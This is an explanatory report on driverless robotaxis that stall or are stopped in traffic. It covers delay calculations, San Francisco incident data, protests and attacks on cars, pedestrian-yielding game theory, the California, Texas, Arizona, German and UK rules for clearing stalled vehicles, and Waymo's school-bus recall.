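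| Street | Vehicles arriving an hour | Vehicles an hour that can still pass | Longest queue | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, quiet | 800 | 900 | None | Almost none |
| Two lanes, busy | 1,200 | 900 | 100 | 25 vehicle-hours |
| Two lanes, busy, with slow merging | 1,200 | 600 | 200 | 67 vehicle-hours |
| One lane, no way round | 400 | 0 | 133 | 40 vehicle-hours |

The third row allows for drivers who slow down as they squeeze past. The example leaves out spillback, which happens when a queue grows long enough to block the junction behind it and delay people on other streets. It also counts a full bus as one vehicle, although a 5-minute delay to a bus carrying 50 people adds up to over 4 hours of lost time.

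In general, if the street normally carries *c* vehicles an hour, *d* arrive and only *r* can pass the stalled car, a blockage of *T* hours causes

*T*² × (*d* − *r*) × (*c* − *r*) / (2 × (*c* − *d*))

vehicle-hours of delay. The formula applies when *d* lies between *r* and *c*. Because *T* is squared, clearing the car in 10 minutes instead of 20 cuts the delay by three-quarters, from 25 vehicle-hours to about 6. How quickly somebody moves the car therefore matters more than how often cars stall, at least in proportion. Halving the number of stalls would only halve the delay.

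A slow start causes far less delay than a stall. If a robotaxi at the front of a queue moves off a second late, ten cars behind it lose ten seconds in total. If it did this at 200 lights a day, it would cause about 33 vehicle-minutes of delay. The stall's 25 vehicle-hours of delay equal about 45 days of these slow starts.

### San Francisco's transit log

SFMTA began recording delays from driverless cars consistently in October 2022, when it told staff to use the term "driverless car" for near misses, collisions and other incidents that held up its buses and trams. Jalopnik's *Watch What Happens When A Self-Driving Car Clogs Up San Francisco Streets*, citing records obtained by Wired, reports 12 such incidents between September 2022 and 8 March 2023. They caused at least 83 minutes of direct delay, or about 7 minutes each. In one, a Waymo stopped facing a bus on a narrow street and stayed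 there until a member of the company's roadside crew arrived.

Robotaxis also made many stops that those reports don't include. Gizmodo reported 92 unplanned stops between May and December 2022, more than 80 of them on roads that transit routes use. If robotaxis spread that year's 7 million miles evenly over the months, there was one known stop for about every 50,000 miles, or 500 days of driving at 100 miles a day. At that rate, the one-second slow starts in the example would add up to roughly ten times as much delay as the stalls. This comparison understates the delay from stalls, because the true number of stops was certainly higher and some of those miles probably had a safety driver on board who could move the car. Even so, the stalls people film may cause less total delay than the slow starts.

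Later records come from the city's Traffic Management Center, which now has a category called "Driverless Car Incidents". Fast Company obtained the centre's data, and *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises the findings. Since 2024, the centre's calls to Waymo to resolve these incidents have averaged about 20 minutes, with no sign of falling. Waymo told Fast Company that it was developing ways to work more smoothly with transit workers.

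The 20-minute average covers only the phone call, and the lane may well be blocked for longer because the car has usually been standing for a while before anybody calls. On the other hand, staff presumably call about the worst cases, and the average leaves out cars that drive off after three minutes. The figure also can't be compared with the 7 minutes from 2022 and 2023 to show a trend, because the earlier logs measured delay to buses and trams. The newer data do suggest that two years of software updates and a much larger operation haven't made the calls any shorter.

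Individual cases can last much longer. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* reported that in May 2026 a woman posted a video of two Waymos that stood at a traffic light in front of her for 50 minutes and ten green lights, until she called 911. Her figures imply one green light every five minutes, which would be unusually slow, so one of them may be off. *Waymo's Robotaxis Racked Up $65,000 In Fines Just In San Francisco* (Dnistran, 2025) reported that Waymo's cars received 124 tickets for obstructing traffic in the city in 2024. Tickets are also an incomplete record, because an officer has to be there to issue one.

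Waymo could replace most of this guesswork by publishing the stop durations it reports confidentially to the state. In an opinion piece, *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, the transport campaigner Hatlestad (2026) calls for the state to release them, along with location data.

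## Why can people stop a driverless car at will?

People can stop a driverless car at will because it won't drive into a person or an object in its way. Some have done so in protest, and others to frighten the passengers.

### The Week of Cone

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars to stop them. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the group also posted a TikTok video showing how. Strong Towns' *Autonomous Taxis Are Causing (Dangerous) Headaches for San Franciscans* describes the group as decentralised and largely anonymous. A reporter from Mission Local (2023) went out with four members on 8 July, the fourth night of action that week. The members rode bicycles with cones in the front baskets and targeted three cars.

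The group called its campaign the "Week of Cone" and timed it for a state vote on expanding robotaxi services, originally due on 13 July. *San Francisco group placing traffic cones on self-driving cars to disable them* (Curry, 2023) quotes one member as saying that residents had never consented to be "human guinea pigs". According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, the protesters also believed the cars were unsafe and took resources away from public transport. Regulators postponed the vote until August and then approved the expansion.

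Press explanations of why a cone on the bonnet stops a driverless car focused on the sensors. Hope (2023), in *Self-Driving Taxis Targeted by Activists in San Francisco*, wrote that a cone confuses them, and The Car Guide's *Self-Driving Car Opponents Have a New Weapon* said that it stops the roof cameras and lidar from working properly. But a cone on the bonnet hides only a small part of the view from the roof, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, describe a low-level safety system, typical of automated vehicles, that stops the vehicle if lidar detects any obstruction within a short distance. A cone on the bonnet would remain within that distance, so such a system would keep the car stopped.

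A human driver would get out and remove the cone, but a coned robotaxi stays put until a technician arrives to reset it, KSL TV reported. Developers could make the software ignore cones on the bonnet, but they would need to be sure that it never mistook a person for one. Three months after the protests, a Cruise car lost track of a woman at its front bumper, drove off and dragged her.

Waymo and Cruise told KQED that they had driven millions of driverless miles without a human death or life-threatening injury. In a statement quoted in CarExpert's *Activists' simple solution to stopping autonomous vehicles*, one company promised to report "unwanted or unsafe interference" to law enforcement. The police, like the fire department, had said the cars weren't ready for public roads. CarExpert also pointed out that some coned cars had stopped in the middle of the street, which was one of the protesters'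 complaints about driverless cars.

### Passengers who can't drive away

In January 2026 a man crossed the road in front of a Waymo in San Francisco, then turned back and began punching its windows. He tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the three passengers for giving money to a robot. One of them, Doug Fulop, described the attack to Griffith for *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*. The passengers called Waymo, which said it would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby, and the software doesn't let riders take the wheel. After about six minutes, bystanders who were cheering the man on distracted him, and the car drove off when he moved away. A police report supported Fulop's account.

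Griffith describes several similar cases. In 2024 a man covered the sensors of a stopped robotaxi with passengers inside, vandals spray-painted another while three women screamed inside, and two men stood in front of a car to harass its passenger, Amina Green. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo and tried to open its doors (SFist, *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked*, 2026). People also spray-painted Waymos and set them on fire there during protests in June 2025. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes another attack that left a passenger in danger.

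Waymo called the January attack a "rare occurrence" but gave no figure. If it provides 20,000 paid rides a day in California, near the bottom of the range it has reported, that is about 7 million a year. Even 100 such attacks a year would affect only about one ride in 70,000. The true number of incidents could be well above the number the press has covered, because a passenger delayed three minutes by a man standing in the road may not report it.

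Passengers drew different conclusions from these encounters. Fulop stopped using Waymo at night. Green still thought Waymo was safer than riding with a human driver, and so did Anders Sorman-Nilsson, the passenger in the e-bike incident. He told The New York Times that the car's cameras were recording everything, and that a human driver might have panicked and made him hand over his wallet.

### The crosswalk game

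Adam Millard-Ball predicted a milder version of this problem before driverless taxis were common. His 2016 paper, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, applies the game of chicken to a car and a pedestrian who both want to go first. He explains that pedestrians usually give way today, even when they have priority, because a driver may be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither, so the pedestrian can step out safely as long as the car has room to stop.

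*Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019), a post on an economics blog, gives example payoffs for this kind of game. The first number in each cell is the pedestrian's payoff and the second is the car's.

| | Car goes | Car stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | −5, −3 | 3, 1 |
| **Pedestrian stays** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria in which both sides make a definite choice. Either the car goes and the pedestrian stays, or the pedestrian goes and the car stays. Road rules and habit normally determine which one occurs. But if the car always stays, the pedestrian gets 3 by going and 0 by staying, so the pedestrian always goes.

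A little doubt about whether the car will stop can change this. If the car goes with probability *q*, the table's payoffs give the pedestrian an expected 3(1 − *q*) − 5*q* from stepping out and *q* from waiting, so stepping out is better only when *q* is below one-third. But −5 is a very mild payoff for being hit by a car. With −10,000 instead, the threshold falls to 3 in 10,004, or about 0.03%. A very small chance that a driver won't stop is therefore enough to keep most people on the pavement.

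The prediction depends on pedestrians knowing which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. Suppose they can't tell, and nine cars in ten are automated and always yield, while the human driver of the tenth fails to yield one time in 100. The overall chance that a car won't yield is 0.1%, still above the threshold, so pedestrians should wait. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise by the sensors on their roofs, so they don't get this protection.

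### Why a planner freezes in a crowd

A car can also get stuck among people who aren't trying to block it. In 2010 the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the "freezing robot" problem. According to their abstract, reproduced in *Lab Meeting November 15, 2010* (fish60, 2010), once a crowd is complex enough, the planning software rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

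One obvious cause is uncertainty about where people will go. The software predicts a range of places where each person might be, and these ranges widen with time until together they cover every way through. Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty has little to do with the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) includes it among the causes, but likewise concludes that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not prevent freezing if the software has no model of how people and robots cooperate.

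The gap formula from the previous section shows why. Suppose a car predicts every pedestrian perfectly and needs a 5-second gap to cross a stream of them. The pedestrians pass at random times and never adjust to the car.

| Pedestrians passing | Average wait for a 5-second gap |
|---|---|
| 30 a minute | 17 seconds |
| 60 a minute | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 120 a minute | 3 hours |

A human driver wouldn't wait three hours, because people slow down or walk round a car that creeps forward. The planner wrongly assumes that nobody will respond to the car.

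Researchers have tried to remove that assumption. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) describes a method that uses a model learned from real pedestrians to predict the paths of the robot and the people around it together. The robot follows its own path in the most likely prediction and recalculates with each new observation. In *Frozone* (2020), the robot instead steers away from areas where it would be likely to freeze. This lowered the rate of freezing in moderately dense crowds, but the researchers say they cannot eliminate it without human cooperation.

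These methods suit a busy crossing after a concert, but they would have done little for Fulop, because his attacker wanted the car to stay where it was.

### A small chance of being hit

Charles Fox and his colleagues think better prediction isn't enough. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models a car and a pedestrian approaching the same spot as a game, with each moving along its own line of squares. Each turn, both simultaneously choose to move one square or two. The game penalizes both slightly for lost time and heavily for a collision. Since both always move forward, the game must end, and the researchers can work backwards from the end to find the best move in each position.

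When the two are equally far from the spot, each does best to yield with a probability that rises as they get closer. Neither is certain to yield, so a small chance of a collision always remains. If one side has more to lose, as a pedestrian does, it should yield more often. Fox told a UK legal review that a car would make no progress without a "credible threat" to hit people or penalise them in some other way. He expected cars to carry out the threat extremely rarely.

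With a large fleet, though, rare events happen often. Suppose 1,000 cars each meet 100 people a day who could step out, and one in ten does. If the cars fail to stop in 0.03% of those 10,000 cases, the threshold above, they hit three people a day. Gentler contact would do less harm each time but would have to happen more often to deter anyone. If being nudged has a payoff of −100, the threshold is about 3%, or roughly 290 nudges a day.

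In the consultation that Fox answered, the UK's law commissions asked whether a car should ever "edge through" pedestrians at some risk of injuring one who doesn't move. According to the Scottish Law Commission, about 60 of the 125 people and organisations that responded were strongly against this, and about 30 argued for it, mostly with limits. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures don't measure public opinion. The car developer Wayve thought edging would probably be necessary in most city centres. Opponents worried about people who are deaf, blind or unable to move quickly, and about giving cars priority over people.

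Camara and Fox accept that programming a car to hit people could count as premeditated killing, and call the idea "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution". They suggest smaller penalties that cars could use more often, such as sounding the horn, spraying water or driving uncomfortably close. For driving close, they calculate a zone in which the car can still stop but the pedestrian can no longer get out of its way, and so has to trust the car to stop.

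Their formulas can be applied to a car 2 metres wide that moves at 2 m/s, about a brisk walk, and needs half a second to react. A person who reacts in one second and walks at 1.1 m/s is in that zone when the car is between about 1.3 and 5.6 metres away. For a person who moves at 0.5 m/s, the zone extends to 10 metres. During the same manoeuvre, the slower person therefore spends about twice as long relying on the car to stop, which supports the objection from disability groups.

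### Do people take advantage?

Camara and Fox review experiments that measure how people weigh saving time against avoiding a collision. In one, pairs of volunteers walked towards each other while lidar tracked them. About 11% of their moves departed from the model's best strategy, but they behaved as though a collision were only as bad as losing about three seconds. The researchers attributed this to the safety of the laboratory, where people acted as if they were competing. In virtual reality, with a simulated automated car approaching, participants cared far more about avoiding a collision than about saving time.

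The virtual reality result suggests that even a small perceived risk makes people cautious. The review doesn't report how many people took part in either experiment, and neither experiment tested whether people step out more readily in front of a car they know will yield. Researchers could test this by sending the same car through the same crossing, sometimes marked as driverless and sometimes apparently driven by a person, and comparing how many pedestrians go first.

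Observations from real roads are more direct but less controlled. The Scottish Law Commission reported many examples of pedestrians stepping in front of automated vehicles during trials, and said some vehicles had trouble leaving a car park because people wouldn't give way. It gave no rate and no comparison with ordinary cars. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire and a video study as further evidence that pedestrians may exploit automated cars once they understand them. The video study is probably stronger evidence, because people may not do at the kerb what they say they would do in a questionnaire.

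The best figures are for drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues analysed Waymo recordings and found that human drivers typically left a gap about a fifth smaller when they cut in ahead of a Waymo than ahead of another human driver. This fits the theory, but the recordings can't show whether drivers recognised the Waymo and expected it to yield.

The strongest prediction, that a car that always yields will make no progress, currently looks wrong. Waymo completes tens of thousands of rides a day in California, and most residents can recognise its cars. These cars may not always yield, and developers have recently made them drive more firmly, but habit, traffic lights and the human drivers in the next lane probably do more to keep them moving. Pedestrians have little reason to learn a new way of crossing while nearly every car still has a human driver. Millard-Ball's gridlock scenario concerns a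 city where automated cars dominate, and no city is close to that yet.

### What the remedies cost

Several respondents to the UK consultation wanted a new offence of obstructing an automated vehicle. UK law already covers much of this behaviour, including blocking the free passage of a road, tampering with a vehicle and dangerously interfering with one. A new offence would mainly clarify the law, but a broad one could also catch people who are just crossing the road, or who have to walk in the carriageway because, like many country roads in Britain, theirs has no pavement. Millard-Ball considers a harsher approach, with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, which would keep cars moving but make things worse for everyone on foot.

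Penalties work only if the police can identify the offender, and a robotaxi's cameras can help with that. Recording may deter a person who would be embarrassed by it, or support a prosecution later. It didn't protect Fulop from a furious man surrounded by a cheering crowd. It also intrudes on passers-by who have done nothing wrong. Safe Street Rebel objected to the cars partly because, it said, the companies worked with the police to record people without their consent. Camara and Fox write that modelling individual pedestrians would require their consent under European data law, and that predictions based on age or gender could breach equality law.

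Developers could also make their cars harder to recognise as driverless. Some say that other road users would treat labelled cars differently and stop them from functioning properly. In the crosswalk game, hiding the label makes pedestrians unsure again whether the car will stop, without making it any less careful. But this uncertainty deters them only because some human drivers are dangerous, and hiding the label deceives people who may need to know that the car is driverless. A police officer trying to direct the car, or a deaf pedestrian looking for a driver's nod, would be worse off.

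Some cars could avoid the conflict. Personal injury lawyers told the consultation that cars could be routed around crowds, and Millard-Ball suggests pedestrian streets with drop-off points at the edge of busy districts. Passengers would have to walk further, a minor inconvenience for most but a serious problem for somebody who took a taxi because they can't walk far.

Better yielding rules wouldn't help passengers under attack. Other respondents to the consultation wanted a car in a crowd to hand control to a person inside, but a robotaxi may carry only people who can't drive or are drunk. Remote staff could tell the car to leave while somebody is close to it, but it might run over the attacker or a bystander the cameras missed. It would be safer to let the car reverse or turn away when its sensors show a clear route, even if a person is standing in front. This would help against a single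 attacker, who can't block both ends at once, but not when five people surround the car.

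## Who has to move a stalled robotaxi, and what does the law demand?

A police officer who finds an ordinary car stopped in a traffic lane can tell the driver to move it, and fine the driver for refusing. Traffic law in most places assumes that a car has a driver. When a robotaxi broke a moving-traffic rule in California, officers had no driver to cite. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a news report on the state's latest rules, calls this a long-standing enforcement gap.

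The enforcement gap was always narrower for stopped cars than for moving ones. A parking ticket goes to the vehicle's owner, so San Francisco could ticket Waymo for obstructing traffic. But a ticket doesn't clear the lane, so the officer must either reach someone who can move the car or move it personally.

### California's 30 seconds

California's main law on this is Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in September 2024. AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) reproduces the text. It puts the duties on the "manufacturer", meaning the company that built the car or fitted it with an automated driving system (ADS). Since 1 July 2026, companies that run cars with nobody on board have had to do the following:

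- Keep a phone line for emergency officials open whenever a car is on the road, free to public agencies, and answer it within 30 seconds.
- Fit each car with a two-way voice link that reaches a remote worker within 30 seconds.
- Give police and firefighters access to the car's manual override in an emergency, if it has one, and train them to use it.
- Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an order from an emergency official.

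The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) included these duties in its own rules for robotaxis and other light driverless vehicles, announced in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Under AB 1777, the DMV can't renew a permit or approve a larger operational design domain (ODD) unless the company certifies that it complies.

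The phone rule addresses the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout. If Waymo had answered each of the city dispatchers' 31 calls within 30 seconds, the dispatchers would have waited at most 15 and a half minutes in total, instead of well over an hour.

However, the limit covers only calls from officials, not a car's own request for help. A company could answer every police call on time and still leave hundreds of cars waiting at dark traffic lights. AB 1777 also doesn't clearly cover a bus driver stuck behind a robotaxi. Its definition of an emergency official names dispatchers, police and first responders, and though the list is open-ended, a bus driver is not an obvious addition.

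The remote worker must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, "or" make it move as the official directs. Read literally, the "or" means a company could comply by employing staff who can only immobilise a car, which doesn't help if the car is already stuck. The legislature almost certainly didn't intend this.

The override rule applies only to cars that have an override, so an officer would depend on remote staff or a tow truck to move a stalled Tesla Cybercab.

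### Orders to keep out

The office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), the bill's author, described the orders to keep out of an area as "opt-in". An agency that wants to issue them notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. After that, an official can issue an order that specifies a place, by street address, junction or coordinates, and how long the order lasts.

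AB 1777's two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its cars. The law sets no deadline for the cars to leave, and an immobilized car can't follow the instruction. The orders should work best on cars that haven't arrived yet.

AB 1777 also defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", which covers an explosion or a shooting. San Francisco's 4 July fireworks were planned, so the city could hardly have used this power to keep robotaxis away beforehand. It might have been able to use it once ambulances couldn't get through, but by then the robotaxis were stuck too.

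### Notices without fines

AB 1777 also created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which police have been able to issue since 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can use the notice to record the alleged violation, time, place and licence plate. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice where the car's registration and insurance papers are kept, or gives it to a company employee who comes to the scene.

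The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The company can contest the notice, which under AB 1777 doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe.

The notice carries no fine. Critics objected that AB 1777 doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report it, according to Land Line, a magazine for lorry drivers. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists DMV powers to restrict where, when and how fast a company's cars may drive, but the enacted text doesn't include them.

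The DMV has since restored most of them by regulation. Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, its rules for commercial service, the department can reduce a company's fleet, hours or area, require a person in each car, or suspend or revoke the permit. It normally gives 30 days' notice of a suspension but can act at once against an imminent hazard. The company can then request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days. According to the department's memo on notices, a company that fails to forward one could face any of these measures.

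The DMV may have trouble finding out that a notice is missing. Under the rules, an officer who makes a traffic stop leaves the notice with the car and relies on the company to forward it. The officer must send the DMV a copy only if there was no traffic stop. That seems to include a stalled car, since nobody has pulled it over.

A small fine would probably achieve little. Waymo's San Francisco tickets came to about $65,000 in 2024. With 20,000 rides a day and a hypothetical average fare of $20, the company would take in that much in about four hours. Losing its permit would stop the business, as happened to Cruise in October 2023. But the DMV is unlikely to suspend a company because one car blocked a lane for 20 minutes, so a single stall may go unpunished. The intermediate restrictions are therefore important, particularly a cap on fleet size, which the DMV could tie to how quickly a company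 clears its stalled cars.

### What companies must report

The California Public Utilities Commission requires companies to report stalls but sets no limit on how long a stall may last. Its 2024 decision, D.24-11-002, has applied in full since 1 April 2025. It covers companies with permits for commercial service, and those in the Commission's pilot programme once they exceed 300 passenger trips in a quarter.

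For each stoppage event of two minutes or more, a company must report where and when the car stopped and when it moved again. It must also report whether the car blocked a travel lane, a bus or cycle lane, a junction, a crossing, a fire station or a railway line. If somebody had to go to the car, the company must report when it sent them and when they arrived.

The fleet totals include both the average and the median time to resolve a stop, which can differ a lot. If 96 of 100 stops last one minute and four last 40 minutes, the median is one minute and the average is about two and a half. The median describes a typical stop, so it doesn't reflect the four long ones. The average does, but a few very long stops can produce the same average as many fairly long ones.

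Zoox and an industry association argued that this data went beyond passenger safety and into the DMV's jurisdiction. The Commission answered that a stopped car may be carrying a passenger or may have been on its way to one who is now stranded, so it requires reports on empty cars too. It rejected the monthly reporting that San Francisco wanted, and has not decided which parts of the reports companies may keep confidential.

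The DMV now requires its own quarterly reports on "vehicle immobilizations". The Commission originally proposed that term but replaced it with "stoppage event" at Waymo's suggestion, so the same stall may appear under different names in the two agencies' reports. The Commission's staff can adjust its forms to match the DMV's.

The DMV's rules also anticipate privately owned driverless cars. Their manufacturers must report each immobilisation, but not the date, time or place. That protects owners' privacy, but a city couldn't use the reports to find out which junctions the cars block.

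### One stalled car, step by step

Suppose an empty robotaxi with a steering wheel stalls at 5 p.m. in one of the two lanes of a busy California street.

1. An officer arrives at 5.05 and uses the car's voice link. A remote worker must answer within 30 seconds.
2. The worker tries to get the car moving with advice. If that succeeds, the stall still counts as a stoppage event, because it has lasted more than two minutes.
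3. If it fails, the officer can move the car by hand. The company must already have given first responders a plan that explains how to remove the car from the road, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). AB 1777 guarantees access to the override only in an emergency. A traffic jam may not be one, unless it holds up "essential public services".
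4. If the car can't drive at all, for instance because its battery is flat, the company sends a crew or a tow truck. Neither AB 1777 nor the DMV's deployment rules set a deadline for its arrival.
5. The officer may write a notice of noncompliance, but doesn't have to. If the company receives one, it has 72 hours to file it.
6. The company includes the stall in its quarterly reports to the DMV and, if the car was working under a Commission permit, to the Commission.

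The deployment rules don't directly specify who has to move the car. The closest they come is requiring the company, when it applies for a permit, to describe how it will deal with a car that has reached a minimal risk condition (MRC) and who is responsible for what. The duty therefore falls on the company, which largely sets its own terms.

Only step 1 has a time limit that affects how long the lane stays blocked. In the earlier example of a busy two-lane street, a 20-minute blockage caused 25 vehicle-hours of delay, and the delay grew with the square of the blockage's length. If the officer would otherwise have spent five of those minutes on hold, the 30-second rule cuts the blockage to 15.5 minutes and the delay to about 15 vehicle-hours, a 40% reduction. A deadline for the crew could reduce the delay further when nobody at the scene can move the car.

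The law is less clear about who pays for removal. AB 1777 makes the phone line free to public agencies, but neither it nor the deployment rules mention towing or staff time. Under ordinary towing law, the registered owner, which for a robotaxi is the company, normally pays for the tow and storage. But if an officer drives the car round the corner, there is no tow to bill for, and the city pays for the officer's time. A set charge for each car that public staff have to move would shift that cost to the company and give it a reason to send its own crews faster. It could also make the company slower to ask for help when an officer is the nearest person who could clear the road.

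### Texas, Arizona and Europe

Texas passed Senate Bill 2807 in 2025, and since late May 2026 companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. Each company must give the state a plan that explains how first responders can contact its support staff and how to safely remove a vehicle from the road. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. A 2017 Texas law had already designated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences.

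Arizona requires a plan similar to California's. Police in Arizona can also issue an ordinary traffic ticket to the company that runs a driverless car when the car commits a moving violation, which police in California can't do. The plans in both states help officers who already know the procedure, but they can't replace a requirement that the company answer the phone quickly.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a named person who can remotely switch off the car's driving function and approve manoeuvres. When a car enters an MRC, the supervisor must contact the people on board without delay and take the steps needed to make the traffic situation safe. This covers the period after the stop more directly than California's rules do. "Without delay" is harder to measure than 30 seconds, but the duty applies whether or not a police officer calls.

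The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles covers vehicle approval and leaves traffic policing and the removal of stalled cars to member states.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes the company responsible for how the car drives from the licensed operator that oversees journeys when nobody on board is responsible for the driving. The Act also gives police powers to stop and seize automated vehicles. Many of the operator's duties depend on regulations, and the government planned to bring the main scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

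| Place | Who answers for a stalled car | How fast | Who may move it | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company's remote staff | 30 seconds to answer an official | Police and firefighters in an emergency, or the company | Restriction or loss of the permit |
| Texas | The company's support staff | Depends on the company's plan | Responders who follow the plan, or the company | Restriction or loss of the authorisation, traffic tickets |
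| Arizona | The company's support staff | Depends on the company's plan | Responders who follow the plan, or the company | Traffic tickets |
| Germany | The technical supervisor | Without delay | The car, once the supervisor approves a manoeuvre, or someone on the spot | Fines, loss of the operating permit |
| UK | The licensed operator | For regulations to settle | For regulations to settle | Fines, loss of the licence |

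California sets the most precise deadline, and Germany identifies the responsible person most clearly. Combining the two rules would fill a gap in each by giving a specific operator both a duty to make the street safe and a deadline for starting.

### The rules in use

California's newest duties have been in force only since July, so there is little experience with them yet. Their first hard test was the San Francisco fireworks, three days after they took effect. The mobile network failed for many people that night, and voice links and remote advice are of little use without it. The DMV requires companies to monitor their cars over a redundant communications network, but a backup doesn't help much if the same crowd has overloaded both networks.

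On 14 August 2026, Utilities Commission staff allowed Waymo to carry paying passengers in more of Northern and Southern California and in a new vehicle, the Ojai. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) gives the reasons.

San Diego's public transport agency had protested, fearing that Waymo cars would block streets or trolley tracks and disrupt its buses, trolleys and transport for disabled people. It cited the San Francisco blackout. It also argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether driverless services come to them. A committee that advises the agency on taxis objected that the service would cost drivers their jobs. Twenty-nine organisations and individuals wrote in support, including groups for blind people, cyclists and victims of drunk driving. They expected fewer crashes and easier travel.

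The staff set the protests aside without deciding whether the fears were justified. Commission rules don't allow a protest on policy grounds when a request follows the Commission's existing orders, and the staff could review only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan was complete. The DMV decides whether the cars drive safely on public roads. The staff directed broader questions to a separate rulemaking that is still open.

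One weakness of this division of work is that neither agency could weigh the evidence from the blackout and the fireworks when it made its decision. The DMV, which had the power to weigh it, approved Waymo's larger area on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout. The Commission made its decision eight months after the blackout and six weeks after the fireworks, but its staff had no authority over blocked streets. The DMV can still restrict a permit it has granted, but it would have to start that process itself.

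In their one relevant question, on 1 May, the Commission's staff asked Waymo for more detail on how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, its measures to limit disruption and its messages to riders. Huneycutt found the answer "responsive", which shows that Waymo had answered the question but not that the Commission had tested whether the plans would work. The question didn't cover the people stuck behind the cars.

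### Local control or one rule

Waymo replied to San Diego that the Commission had already refused to give cities a veto, because that would create a patchwork of local regulations. There is a good case for uniform rules, since robotaxis cross city boundaries several times an hour, and a fleet that had to use a different hotline, form and removal procedure in each city would make more mistakes. First responders also benefit if every company's car works the same way.

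The case for local control is strongest on questions that depend on local knowledge. A city knows which streets its ambulances use and which junctions flood, and its staff have to deal with cars that stop there. California's cities are currently informed about robotaxi service but have no vote on it. Before a company starts service, the DMV requires it to certify that it has sent the local authorities a list of the roads its cars will use, the hours of operation and a contact.

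These positions are closer than they look, because keep-out orders under AB 1777 already combine a uniform state procedure with local decisions about where and when to use it. The state could extend the orders to planned events, so that a city could keep robotaxis out of a fireworks crowd with the same message it sends about a fire. That would give San Diego some control over robotaxi access to its trolley tracks without a veto over the service, although it wouldn't satisfy the taxi drivers, who object to the competition.

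The companies' argument for one rule also applies to state laws, including California's. Fischer (2026) reports in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the US transportation secretary asked Congress in July for a pilot programme that could override state laws to avoid a patchwork. California's vehicle code already gives way to federal vehicle safety regulations where the two conflict. A weak national rule could therefore leave the state's police with less power than they have now.

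A bill from Rep. Kevin Mullin of California would take much of the state's approach nationwide. According to Fischer, it would require a hotline with a 30-second response and let officials order driverless cars out of an area for up to 72 hours, with two minutes to comply. Unlike California's notices, it would carry civil penalties. NHTSA, which warned developers in July about interference with emergency crews, would have two years to write minimum standards for how the cars support responders. Congress had not passed the bill when Fischer described it at the end of July.

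## Do bolder robotaxis make the opposite mistakes?

Cities have mostly complained about robotaxis that stop in the way. A company can respond by making its cars hesitate less, as Waymo reportedly did in 2025. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued five recalls over cars that drove on when they should have stopped or kept out.

### The move to firmer driving

SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* relays a report that Waymo had made its driving software more aggressive so that the cars would drive confidently. SlashGear says the report came out around the time a Waymo drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles in December 2025. It suggests that the cars may have driven more rashly afterwards, but it quotes nobody at Waymo and gives no measurements, so it's hard to tell how much the driving changed.

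The motive for bolder driving is easier to understand, since a robotaxi that waits for large gaps delays the people behind it and invites other drivers to cut in. Waymo has also taken two better-documented steps against needless stopping. After the San Francisco blackout, it updated its cars to cross dark signals more decisively. Its software already had features to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, but in autumn 2025 those features did not work as intended.

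### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side) is extended, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA opened an investigation after the press reported that a Waymo had come out of a side street and passed in front of a bus displaying both signals.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed that December. A car would stop for a bus, or start to, and the software would then classify the car as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. So the car drove on to clear the way. The anti-blocking features were already in the software, but they began to do this beside school buses only after a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior.

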